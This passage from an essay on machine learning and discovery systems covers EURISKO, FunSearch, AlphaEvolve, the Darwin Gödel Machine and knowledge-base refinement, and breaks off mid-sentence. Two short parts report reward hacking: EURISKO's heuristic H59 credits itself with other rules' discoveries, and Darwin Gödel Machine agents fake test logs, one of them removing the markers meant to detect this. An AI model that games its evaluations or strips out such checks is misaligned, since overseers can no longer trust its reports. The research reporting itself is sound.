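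EURISKO's fleet for the 1981 national tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, an opponent with 20 ships sank about 15 of EURISKO's in the first exchange of fire and lost five. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the opponent had one. The fleet also included a tiny ship that almost nothing could hit. EURISKO had found this design by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor of an otherwise terrible fleet.

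EURISKO's fleet won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules to remove the loopholes EURISKO had found, but it won again in 1982 with a very different fleet, which was fast and unarmoured. Many of the old designs were now illegal or useless, but most of the general heuristics still worked, including the heuristic of going almost to the extreme. This is good evidence that EURISKO had learned more than a single winning design.

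EURISKO had learned mostly about the rulebook. For example, under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat points out that such discoveries have little to do with real naval warfare.

Lenat also contributed much to the result. About every 12 hours of computing, he looked through what EURISKO had done, deleted heuristics he considered bad and rewarded those he liked. He gives himself roughly 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and thinks neither could have won alone. In the terms of *Models of Learning Systems*, he was part of the critic, so the victories show what he and the program could do together.

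#### Worth without work

One of the first heuristics EURISKO wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see what it did. H59 turned out to be adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever any rule produced a highly rated conjecture. This was an unusual failure of credit assignment because the learned rule had changed the records used to assign credit. The rules could edit all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard, so Lenat eventually prevented them from editing a small part of the program.

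Another heuristic was that all heuristics written by the machine were terrible and should be deleted. That heuristic happened to be one of the first EURISKO deleted, which ended the problem.

The program's control loops were also concepts, because Lenat wanted EURISKO to be able to improve them. This made it easier for the program to explain what it was doing and to detect when it might be stuck in an infinite loop. But whenever EURISKO modified its control code, it introduced a bug. Lenat attributes this to the program's poor grasp of programming and of learning. It had some success with smaller pieces of code, sometimes replacing a slow equality test with a faster one, but most of its replacements were useless or wrong.

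### Why did AM work at all?

In their 1984 paper *AM*, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna used Lenat's thesis to illustrate a general complaint about artificial intelligence, that researchers built impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them and so left others little to build on. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". The code did differ from the thesis, which lists 243 rules. Lenat had merged some of them, so the running program had about 150, some of them very long.

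Lenat and John Seely Brown gave their explanation of AM's success in the same volume of the same journal, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They credited the way AM represented its concepts. As Lenat explains, AM was really searching through short LISP programs. Its definition of a set of sets was a test in two parts:

- the thing is a set, and
- every one of its elements is a set.

If AM replaced "set" with "list" throughout a definition, it got a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. John McCarthy had based LISP on mathematical foundations, so many mathematical ideas have short definitions in it, and a small change to one often gives another. Heuristics have no such relationship to LISP, so the same kind of editing ruined them. AM's reliance on short definitions also explains its decline, since its later definitions ran to half a page and small changes to them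 rarely made sense.

This differs from Lenat's 1980 explanation that AM had run out of suitable heuristics. The two explanations suggest different remedies, and both may be partly right. A direct test would have been to keep AM's heuristics but store its concepts in a less suitable language. Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to find out what caused its successes and failures.

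Kenneth Haase, at MIT, tried to find out by building a similar program, CYRANO. In *Discovery Systems* (1986) he accepts the argument about LISP but considers it incomplete. Multiplication was one edit away from AM's starting definitions and the divisors of a number were five edits away, so a search through every possible edit would eventually have found both. He thinks AM's real achievement was defining numbers and singling out primes as interesting. Each useful concept AM named made further definitions shorter, which changed which concepts it could reach next.

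Haase's later paper, also called *Discovery Systems* (1987), concludes that a program can keep going only if its new concepts can serve as material for the rules that produced them. The rule that gave AM its numbers, CANONIZE, failed this requirement. It takes a loose test and a strict one and looks for a function $f$ such that

$$\text{loose}(x, y) \iff \text{strict}(f(x), f(y)).$$

For AM, the loose test was "same size" and the strict one was "equal". The function it found replaces every item in a collection with the symbol T, so $(a, b, c)$ and $(x, y, z)$ both become $(T, T, T)$. Lenat recognised these rows of Ts as numbers and named them. CANONIZE worked by recognising a few simple changes to lists, such as replacing or reordering their items. It could do nothing more with a row of identical Ts, and AM never used the rule again.

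CYRANO instead forms the class of all collections of a given size and carries existing operations over to the new classes. Joining a list of three items to a list of two gives a list of five, so joining lists becomes addition. The program produced numbers from set theory, but by March 1987 it hadn't advanced far enough to show which of its many possible new concepts it should ignore, so it didn't settle what had gone wrong with AM.

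### Language models as a source of variations

The modern version of this search uses a language model to rewrite programs. The basic method has five steps:

1. A person writes a starting program and an automatic test that gives any program a score.
2. The system picks a few high-scoring programs from those it has saved and shows them to the language model.
3. The model writes a new version.
4. The system runs the new version and scores it, discarding it if it crashes or breaks the rules.
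5. The system saves the best programs, usually along with some different ones to keep the search from narrowing too soon, and returns to step 2.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch applied this method to cap sets (Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, 2023). The points are lists of $n$ digits, each 0, 1 or 2. The aim is to choose as many points as possible with no three on a line, meaning that no three add up to zero modulo 3 in every position. For $n = 2$, the points 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding 22 would break the rule, because $00 + 11 + 22$ gives 33, which is 00 modulo 3.

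FunSearch builds cap sets with a fixed program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that completes no line. The model rewrites only the function that sets the priorities, which is a heuristic in the sense Samuel and Lenat used. For $n = 8$, where there are 6,561 points, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. It also found rules for packing items into bins that beat standard ones, and people could read the resulting code.

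In 2025 Alexander Novikov and colleagues extended the method in *AlphaEvolve*. FunSearch evolved a single short function, whereas AlphaEvolve could change whole programs hundreds of lines long. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

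Work published in 2026 went further. Ansh Nagda, Prabhakar Raghavan and Abhradeep Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to write search algorithms for Ramsey numbers, and improved the lower bounds for five of them. One result shows that there can be a group of 60 people in which no three all know each other and no 13 are all strangers. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues also trained the language model on its own scored attempts at the problem it was solving. This made the model, the source of variations in the scheme of *Models of Learning Systems*, part of the system that learns.

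All these systems depend on how often a variation is useful and how quickly the system can test it. If one variation in 500 is useful, a search needs about 500 tests for each success. EURISKO's battles took between two and 30 minutes each, so a much lower rate would have made its search too slow, and Lenat thought a rate of one in a billion would put a problem out of reach in the 1980s. FunSearch could test millions of programs because checking a cap set is quick.

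AM produced useful variations because LISP happened to suit mathematics, and EURISKO because Lenat had spent years redesigning its slots. A language model can produce them because it has learned from a vast amount of human code what programmers tend to write and change. It can edit a page of code without breaking it, which AM's operators could not, and it doesn't need a new representation for every subject. This strongly supports Lenat and Brown's view that the quality of the variations matters most, though training on human code also makes it harder to tell how much of a discovery was already in the training data.

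FunSearch and AlphaEvolve need a person to supply the problem and a way to score solutions, whereas AM chose its own questions and judged what was interesting. The heuristics that the newer systems find also usually apply to only one problem. EURISKO's rule about going nearly to the extreme was less precise, but it still worked after the rules of the game changed.

### Programs that improve their own improvers

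If a program can improve a heuristic for packing bins, it might also improve the part of itself that makes the improvements. *A Model for Learning Systems*, by Reid Smith, Tom Mitchell and colleagues (1977), proposed a layered design in which the top layer stays fixed, and *Models of Learning Systems* took up that design the next year. EURISKO was an attempt to do without fixed layers by letting any heuristic work on any other, and H59 was one result.

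In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a stricter design, the Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible for practical programs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives it tools and instructions. The agent reads records of its failures, proposes an improvement to its own program and writes the new code. If the new agent still works, the system tests it on programming tasks and adds it to an archive. Any agent in the archive can become the parent of the next one, so a change that doesn't help at first may still lead to one that does.

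After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which tests several programming languages. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing among them. The system improved less without the archive, and also when the agent making the changes was kept fixed. The improved agent still did better than the original when both used a different language model, so the gains weren't specific to one model.

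The language model's weights and the rules for choosing parents and scoring agents never changed, so the system still had a fixed top layer. It improved the agent's ability to write code, which helps the agent modify itself because the agent is made of code. EURISKO lacked this advantage because getting better at designing fleets did not make it better at programming.

The Darwin Gödel Machine had a problem similar to EURISKO's H59, because its agents could also alter the evidence used to judge them. Some agents claimed to have run tests on their code when they hadn't, and wrote fake logs of the tests passing. The researchers used special markers in the output to detect this, and scored agents on how rarely they did it. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions. The researchers caught this because they kept a record of every change.

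The effect of such methods on AI research itself is harder to measure than a benchmark score. AlphaEvolve offers an unusually direct case. It made an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their total training time by 1%. The gap between the two figures is typical of a long process: speeding up one part helps only as much as that part contributes to the whole. If a part takes a fraction $f$ of the time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the overall speed-up is

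$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

An assistant that makes coding ten times as fast will speed up a project by only about 1.8 times if coding was half the work.

People can badly misjudge how AI affects the speed of their work. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. By February 2026, METR's follow-up suggested that developers from the original group were about 18% faster with AI, though the range of uncertainty included a slight slowdown. METR considered this figure unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to do some tasks without AI and had left those tasks out of the experiment. The effect gets harder to measure as the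 tools improve, because a controlled comparison needs people who are willing to work without them. These trials measured ordinary software work, with tools much weaker than those of late 2026.

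## Why should a machine learn instead of being told?

EURISKO searched for heuristics in set theory and number theory, which mathematicians had already studied for generations. It seems wasteful to make a machine rediscover what people already know. In his 1983 chapter *Why Should Machines Learn?*, Herbert Simon made this argument against most machine learning.

### Simon's copying argument

People learn slowly. A medical student spends years acquiring what the teachers already know, and the next student has to start from the beginning, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. But once one computer program has some knowledge, we can copy it into any number of others. Simon therefore doubted that there was much point in making computers learn the slow human way when a programmer could put the knowledge in directly.

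Simon allowed some exceptions. A system may be so complex that nobody can modify it by hand, even if they know exactly what it needs to know. He also saw value in programs that model human learning for psychology, and in programs that discover things nobody knows yet.

Scott replied that "just programming" the knowledge in may be harder than it sounds. Building an expert system takes at least a specialist and a knowledge engineer, who extracts the specialist's knowledge and writes it down as rules. The work is laborious, and the specialist may be unable to state much of what they know. A chess grandmaster, for example, can describe a general approach to the game but can't supply an algorithm that plays as well as they do.

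Human students learn without such an algorithm. Even a poor teacher usually teaches much of what a very good one would, because students build most of their understanding themselves by working on practice problems. Otherwise, Scott argues, programming a machine to write programs would be as easy as teaching an introductory programming course. Machines now write programs, and they learned how from huge collections of code, after decades in which nobody managed to write the skill down as rules.

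Scott accepts that a machine may learn as slowly as a person, and that it makes sense to start it off with as much expertise as possible. Copying is still a great advantage, since one machine can learn from experience and a thousand copies can then share the result. But copying only spreads knowledge that some system already has, and Scott points out that only learning creates new knowledge. Simon's argument is therefore a good reason not to make every machine learn the same thing, but it is much weaker as an argument against having any machine learn it.

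### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

In practice, getting knowledge out of an expert could take a lot of work. DENDRAL, a Stanford project that began in 1965, developed programs to work out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry and other data. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993) recounts how the project's developers showed an early version to Carl Djerassi, a leading authority on mass spectrometry, who saw how stupid it was. They asked him what knowledge the program lacked. One of his chemists, Alan Duffield, then worked with Buchanan almost daily to transfer the missing expertise.

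DENDRAL rivalled chemists who were not specialists in the problem on the classes of compounds its knowledge covered. Its developers concluded that competence comes mainly from specific knowledge of the subject, and that with such knowledge even a simple method of inference is enough. They call this the knowledge principle. Most researchers at the time were instead looking for more powerful general methods of reasoning.

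If competence depends on knowledge, the supply of knowledge limits what anyone can build, a problem researchers called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Bloomfield writes in *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction* that extracting and encoding an expert's knowledge typically took months of intensive work, and that what the expert left out could matter more than the rules they stated.

In 1983 Jaime Carbonell, Michalski and Mitchell arranged the ways round the bottleneck by how much inference the learner has to do. The more it infers, the less its teacher has to do. For powdery mildew, a disease of soybeans, the scale starts with a programmer writing the diagnosis into the code, so that the machine infers nothing. Next, an expert tells the program that mildew on the upper side of a leaf is a sign of the disease, and the program has to turn this advice into a rule it can use. Then the program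 is given data on plants that someone has already diagnosed, and works out the rule for itself. At the far end, it is given data on plants without any diagnoses, and has to discover which differences between them are worth treating as a disease.

### Diagnosing soybean diseases

In *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (1980), Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two ways of acquiring rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They wrote one set of rules from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they make diagnoses. The program AQ11 derived the other set from diagnosed cases. The paper covered 15 diseases and described each case by 35 features (Mooney, 1990). The archived data, in *Large Soybean Database* (1988), consist of 290 training cases and 340 test cases.

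Both sets of rules gave each disease a score between 0 and 1. In the experts' version, the important signs of a disease counted for 80% of its score and merely confirming signs for 20%. Suppose that in August a plant has abnormal leaves with mildew on their upper side, in normal weather. All three important signs of powdery mildew are present, and one of the two confirming signs (temperature at least normal, but not low rainfall), so the score is

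$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9.$$

The system offered the disease with the highest score, along with any others within 0.2 of it. Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, give these results for the 340 test cases:

| Result | Experts' rules | AQ11's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
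| Correct disease among those offered | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases offered | 2.90 | 2.64 |

#### Was the comparison fair?

The test compared AQ11 with a written version of the plant pathologists' method, not with the pathologists at work. The written version did badly, but the pathologists' own diagnoses counted as correct, so by this standard they made no mistakes.

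The way the researchers turned that method into numbers may be partly at fault. The experts' rules nearly always included the correct disease among those offered but often failed to rank it first, and the ranking depended on the scoring formula. In the example above, downy mildew scores 0.79, so the system offers it as an alternative, even though downy mildew grows on the *lower* side of the leaf. The formula averages seven important signs, so getting this one wrong lowers the score only slightly, though a pathologist would probably consider it decisive. Michalski and colleagues say they assumed the 80% and 20% weights, but they chose a way of combining conditions and a minimum score separately for each set of rules, which helped both. If they used the test cases to make those choices, the results overstate how well both sets perform.

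Ben-David and Mandel (1995) point out in *Classification Accuracy* that AQ11 had prior knowledge of the subject from experts, so the experiment compared a mixture of learning and telling with telling alone. AQ11 also learned from cases in the same collection as the test cases. One of the two alternatives in its rule for purple seed stain requires only normal leaves, abnormal seeds and seeds of normal size, and doesn't mention purple. These conditions may be enough to separate the disease from the others on the list, but they would also fit an unlisted disease that damages seeds without shrinking them.

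*Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) reports that Marion Edwards tried to check the published scores in 1991 and couldn't reproduce them, even for simple rules. Edwards had the archived data and suspected that they differed from the original file. Two of the experts' rules conflicted with the archived data. One associated a root rot with low rainfall, but all ten archived cases had high rainfall. For a leaf disease, the archive and a second file from Michalski disagreed about whether rainfall had been low or high, so it was impossible to tell whether the experts or the data were wrong.

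Ben-David and Mandel ran a cleaner test of whether people can state the rules they use. Students graded 100 imaginary lecturers based on four qualities, such as teaching method and attitude to students, and then wrote rules describing how they did it. Of the 39 who graded, only 14 completed the rules to their own satisfaction. The researchers trained neural networks on 70% of each student's grades and used the rest to compare the network with that student's rules. The networks had a lower error for all 14 students, with an average squared error of 0.32 against 1.27 for the rules. Grading took most students less than 20 minutes, and writing the rules took more than an hour.

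This is better evidence for Scott's claim than the soybean result, because each student's own judgements were the standard and the networks had no advice from experts. But the study was small, the task was easy, and the students had no chance to revise their rules, as a knowledge engineer and an expert would over many months.

Bloomfield objects that learning from examples may only move the bottleneck. Someone still has to choose the examples and the features, and an expert who can't explain their skill may not know which ones matter. If every patient in a set of records has a different age, a program can classify them perfectly by age and learn nothing about the disease. Bloomfield also gave a commercial program ten points on a plane, each labelled by whether it lay on the line $X = Y$. The program could test only one coordinate at a time, so it divided the plane into rectangles and never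 found the rule. LEX failed on $\int x\ln x\,dx$ because its language couldn't express the right concept either.

### Rules that no chemist had written down

AQ11 learned to reproduce diagnoses that people could already make, while Meta-DENDRAL searched for new knowledge. The DENDRAL team wanted a program to take over some of the work of acquiring rules. They gave it molecules of known structure with their measured spectra, so the "right answers" came from an instrument rather than an expert's judgement.

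The program worked in three stages. First, it listed the ways each molecule might plausibly break and matched the resulting fragments with peaks in the spectrum. For this it used what the team called the half-order theory, which Lindsay and colleagues describe as allowing at most three bonds to break, none of them double or triple, and at most two hydrogen atoms to move between fragments. Second, it started from a very general rule about which bonds break and added details of the surrounding atoms as long as the evidence improved. Third, it merged, narrowed or widened the resulting rules and discarded redundant ones.

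In their 1978 account of the program, Buchanan and Mitchell give the score it used to compare rules:

$$\text{score} = I\,(P + U - 2N).$$

Here $P$ is the number of peaks a rule predicts correctly, $U$ is the number of those that no other rule predicts, $N$ is the number it predicts wrongly, and $I$ is the average intensity of the correct peaks. Suppose a rule predicts 20 peaks correctly, 8 of them uniquely, and 7 wrongly. The part in brackets is $20 + 8 - 14 = 14$. If an extra condition reduces these numbers to 18, 7 and 1, it becomes $18 + 7 - 2 = 23$. The narrower rule scores higher at the same average intensity, although it predicts fewer peaks correctly. A few wrong predictions do not eliminate a rule, which matters when the data are noisy.

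Meta-DENDRAL rediscovered known rules for amines and estrogens. It also found rules for three families of steroids, the mono-, di- and triketoandrostanes, for which chemists had not published any. Buchanan and colleagues reported them in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* in 1976. A programmer could not have entered these rules, so they fall under Simon's exception for discovery. But the program relied on a theory of plausible breaks, a vocabulary for describing molecules and well-chosen families of compounds, all supplied by chemists. Its success is a good argument for giving a machine a lot of knowledge before it starts learning.

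### Cyc: entering common sense by hand

Lenat drew much the same conclusion from AM and EURISKO. Both programs slowed down when they ran out of relevant knowledge, and he came to think that a system mostly learns things close to what it already knows. A program that knows almost nothing can't learn from a newspaper article because it can't understand it. Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's founders, proposed in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* that people should enter common-sense knowledge by hand until a program knew enough to read and learn the rest.

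Lenat began this work in 1984 with a project called Cyc. Its staff wrote down in formal logic facts too obvious to put in an encyclopedia, such as that people can't be in two places at once or that parents usually love their children. In one of Lenat's demonstrations of why this might be useful, a user asks for a picture of someone smiling, and Cyc finds one captioned "A man helping his daughter take her first step". No word in the caption matches the request, but Cyc connects the two by combining rules: parents love their children, people are happy when someone they love achieves something important, and happy people smile.

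An answer of this kind comes with its proof, so a user can see which rule caused a mistake and correct it. A new rule can also combine with millions of others at once, whereas a program that learns from examples may need many cases to learn the same fact. Cyc also had practical uses, such as helping medical researchers at the Cleveland Clinic turn questions in English into precise searches of patient records.

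In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 2017 it had about 24.5 million rules and facts, after more than 1,000 person-years. That is roughly five minutes of work for each one, which is very little time for writing knowledge in formal logic. But the amount needed kept growing. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected reading to take over from hand entry in the mid-1990s, but Cyc never became able to learn most new knowledge without people.

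Language models now routinely make inferences like the one about the smiling father, though nobody gave them a rule about parents. This is strong evidence against the view that a machine needs hand-written common sense before it can learn from text. Systems that reason from hand-written rules still have the advantage of producing proofs that a person can check, so in 2023 Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed combining the two kinds of system.

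### The Bitter Lesson

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton gives the best-known argument against building human knowledge into programs. He describes a pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Then progress stalls, and a breakthrough eventually comes from search or learning methods that make better use of growing computing power. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only methods for finding and representing knowledge, not what people have already found.

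Go provides the clearest experiment. In 2017, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero entirely by self-play, giving it the rules but no human games. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. They also trained a similar network on games by human experts, which was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught network overtook it at playing Go within a day. Samuel had measured his program's progress by its agreement with masters, but the Go result shows that a program can agree less with experts and still play better.

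The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people still supply knowledge, but in different places, such as the design of the network. Successful vision networks, for example, are designed to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture. A network without that design would need far more data to learn to do so. Go is also an unusually favourable case for learning from nothing. One side wins every game, so even two players who move at random produce successes to learn from, and the computer can play millions of games at no risk. A program that proposes random drugs has no guarantee of any successes to learn from, and its proposals can't be tested by the million without risk.

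### Human text or a machine's own experience?

Language models don't clearly support either side of this argument. They rely on enormous amounts of computing, as Sutton recommends, but most of what they learn comes from what people have written. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that they do not learn from experience at all, because a model trained to predict text learns what a person would say in a situation but doesn't act, see what happens and adjust. He also said that such a model has no goal in the world, so nothing makes one answer better than another.

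Sutton uses "experience" more narrowly than most definitions in this field. Mitchell's definition counts a library of masters' games as experience, and a library of text too. Sutton objects to text as a source because it records the outcomes of other people's actions, and the model can't test what it reads.

Silver and Sutton had set out the alternative that April in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that human data are running out in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that imitation can't take a system far beyond what people know. A machine trained only on texts from 300 years ago would explain the world in Newton's terms, and would need to run its own experiments to find out where Newton was wrong. They want agents that learn continuously over months or years, with rewards based on measurable results. A health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's heart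 rate and sleep.

Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for proving theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. This supports their claim that learning from experience can go far beyond what people have supplied, but it also shows how useful the human proofs were at the start.

Patel argued in a reply to the interview that imitation and trial and error work together, because a model that has learned from text makes attempts good enough to reward. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, added that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run within hours because evolution has already shaped its brain, and Karpathy regards training on text as a crude substitute for evolution.

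The 2026 experiments on reinforcement learning mostly support these replies. One of Qu's models gained nothing from trial and error until it had seen some demonstrations, and Cai and colleagues got their gains by adding a teacher's solutions. But the networks that Abdulsalam and colleagues trained found shortcuts that nobody had shown them. Demonstrations made success possible, at least in these small models, and practice then took them beyond what they had been shown.

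These experiments all train a model on problems with an automatic check and then stop, so none of them tests Sutton's other demand, that a system should keep learning while people use it. Ordinary use often provides no such check, and a measurement can be a poor substitute. A health assistant that learns only from heart rate might discourage its user from exercising. Silver and Sutton would let the user's feedback adjust how the system combines its measurements, so a person still has to tell the machine what counts as doing better.

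## How is a faulty knowledge base repaired?

The experts' rules for diagnosing soybean diseases were worth keeping but too unreliable to use unchanged. Knowledge-base refinement, also called theory refinement or theory revision, changes an imperfect knowledge base so that it agrees with observed cases. It eases the knowledge acquisition bottleneck because an expert needs to supply only roughly correct rules and some cases with known answers.

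The change should also be small. A program could fit any set of cases by adding a separate rule for each one, but those rules would be useless for new cases. If the original rules are roughly right, keeping most of them preserves knowledge that the available cases don't test. Mooney and Ourston (1994), in *A Multistrategy Approach to Theory Refinement*, suggest measuring a change by the number of symbols it adds or deletes. Finding the smallest change would take far too much computing, so practical programs make a fairly small one.

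### Four repairs to the definition of a cup

Mooney and Ourston illustrate the problem with seven rules:

1. An object is a cup if it is stable, liftable and an open vessel.
2. It is stable if it has a bottom and the bottom is flat.
3. It is liftable if it is graspable and light.
4. It is graspable if it has a handle.
5. It is graspable if it is narrow and made of Styrofoam.
6. It is graspable if it is narrow and ceramic.
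7. It is an open vessel if it has a hollow that points upwards.

The rules are tested on six objects. All six are light and have a flat bottom and an upward-pointing hollow, so whether each counts as a cup depends on whether it is graspable.

| Object | Cup? | Handle | Width | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Narrow | Styrofoam |
| B | Yes | Yes | Medium | Ceramic |
| C | Yes | Yes | Medium | Ceramic |
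| D | No | No | Narrow | Neither |
| E | No | No | Medium | Styrofoam |
| F | No | No | Medium | Ceramic |

The seven rules classify all six correctly. A faulty version can be too strict and reject real cups, or too lax and accept things that are not cups. Each fault can be repaired in two basic ways.

| Fault | Objects it gets wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 4 also requires the object to be narrow | B and C | Drop a condition |
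| Rule 4 is missing | B and C | Add a rule |
| Rule 5 doesn't require the object to be narrow | E | Add a condition |
| An extra rule makes every light object graspable | D, E and F | Remove a rule |

The first two faults produce the same errors, so the errors alone don't show which repair is right. This is the credit assignment problem again, applied to rules instead of moves. Programs for refining knowledge bases differ mainly in how much of this diagnosis they leave to a person.

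### TEIRESIAS: an expert traces the error

TEIRESIAS, which Randall Davis developed at Stanford in 1976, helped an expert search for the fault and left the judgements to the expert. It worked on MYCIN, an expert system that identified the bacteria likely to be causing an infection and recommended antibiotics. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) prints a complete session. MYCIN had concluded that a patient's infection might come from *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas*. The expert said that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that MYCIN had missed two other candidates, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

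TEIRESIAS started from MYCIN's wrong answer and displayed the rule that had produced it, Rule 184. One condition of the rule was that the organism's category was unknown. The expert approved the rule but thought this condition should have failed, because MYCIN should have inferred that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displayed the two rules that could have led to that conclusion and marked the condition that had failed in each. The expert approved both rules and agreed that neither applied to this patient, so a rule had to be missing.

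The expert typed in a new rule with two conditions, the type of infection and a sample from a normally sterile part of the body. TEIRESIAS compared it with a statistical summary it had built from the existing rules. Most rules about an organism's category that mentioned these two factors also mentioned how the organism had entered the body. TEIRESIAS therefore suggested a third condition, that the organism had entered through the gut, as it had in this patient. The expert accepted, and when MYCIN ran again, all three errors were gone. Knowing the category blocked Rule 184 and allowed another rule to infer the two missing bacteria.

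Davis points out that an expert can say what is missing from one line of reasoning much more easily than answer "What should I know about the patient?" But the session was a demonstration in which Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule, and the program addresses the expert as "Dr. Davis". TEIRESIAS also checked the repair only on the patient whose case had exposed the fault, and a rule that helps one patient can cause mistakes with others. The suggested third condition made the new rule more like the existing ones, which is weak evidence that the condition was medically necessary.

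### SEEK: counting the cases for and against a change

Peter Politakis and Sholom Weiss designed SEEK to use a whole collection of solved cases. They described it in *Using Empirical Analysis to Refine Expert System Knowledge Bases* (1984), with rules for diagnosing connective tissue diseases. A typical rule required certain numbers of major and minor findings, without specifying which.

For each rule, SEEK counted the cases that suggested making it more general and those that suggested making it more specific. Suppose a rule requires three major findings, but twelve patients with the disease went undiagnosed because they had only two, while the rule gave three other patients a wrong diagnosis. SEEK would suggest requiring two major findings. It could then rerun every stored case with the change to show the expert how many diagnoses improved and how many got worse.

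In SEEK, the expert decided which suggestions to try and which to keep. SEEK2, which Allen Ginsberg, Weiss and Politakis described in 1988, could run the whole cycle without a person. It could change how many findings a rule required, but Mahoney and Mooney (1993) point out in *Combining Connectionist and Symbolic Learning to Refine Certainty-Factor Rule Bases* that it had no way to add a rule. It therefore could not have made the repair in Davis's example.

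### EITHER: three kinds of reasoning

EITHER, a system by Dirk Ourston and Raymond Mooney at the University of Texas, can make all four repairs without an expert. Suppose the cup rules lack rule 4, the one about handles.

EITHER first uses deduction, trying to prove from the rules that each object is a cup. It fails for B and C. It then uses abduction, working back from an observation to assumptions that would explain it. B is ceramic but too wide for rule 6, so it would pass if rule 6 didn't require a narrow object. It would also pass if rule 5 required neither a narrow object nor Styrofoam. The same is true of C.

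EITHER first tries the change that corrects the most objects for each condition dropped. Changing rule 6 corrects two objects by dropping one condition, while changing rule 5 would mean dropping two. But the change to rule 6 wrongly classifies object F as a cup, so EITHER rejects it and uses induction to learn a new rule for "graspable". The positive examples are B and C, and the negative ones are D, E and F, since each of those would count as a cup if it were graspable. EITHER passes these examples to ID3, a program that learns by choosing the features that best separate them. Having a handle is the only feature that separates B and C from the rest, so the new rule is the missing rule 4.

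The procedure for a lax rule is similar. If rule 5 has lost its requirement that the object be narrow, the knowledge base wrongly classifies E as a cup. EITHER first tries removing the rule, but then A is no longer classified as a cup. It therefore compares A with E, finds that they differ in width, and restores the condition.

If the examples contain no errors, EITHER always ends with rules that classify all of them correctly, but the rules may still be wrong. For example, when every rule for "graspable" is missing, EITHER learns that an object is graspable if it has a handle, or if it is narrow and made of Styrofoam. These rules fit all six example objects but would reject a narrow ceramic cup without a handle, because the examples included no such cup.

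#### Refinement as diagnosis

The same methods can diagnose a fault by starting from correct knowledge and changing it until it reproduces the faulty behaviour, so that the change shows what went wrong. Mooney's *Automated Knowledge-Base Refinement* describes how FORTE, a successor to EITHER, did this with a model of part of the Space Shuttle's thruster system. FORTE received the correct model and the simulated behaviour of a system with a leak. It deleted the rule that the fuel leaving the tank equals the fuel building up in the pipes beyond it, which implied that some fuel was going elsewhere.

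A related program, ASSERT, diagnosed students' misunderstandings of the programming language C++. It changed a correct set of rules until they produced a student's wrong answers, then used the changes to choose what to teach. Mooney and Shavlik (2021) report in *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement* that, in an experiment with 100 students, those taught this way did significantly better on a later test than those who received only basic instruction.

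### KBANN: turning rules into a neural network

EITHER edits rules directly. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik, at the University of Wisconsin, instead translated the rules into a neural network and trained it on the cases. *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994) describes their method, called KBANN.

Each conclusion in the rules becomes a unit in the network, and each condition becomes a connection into that unit. All these connections start with the same weight $v$, usually 4. A rule with $P$ conditions gets the threshold

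$$\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)v.$$

The rule for a cup has three conditions (stable, liftable and open vessel), so its threshold is $2.5 \times 4 = 10$. When all three are true, the unit receives a total of 12, which is above the threshold. When only two are true, it receives 8, which is below. The unit's output is

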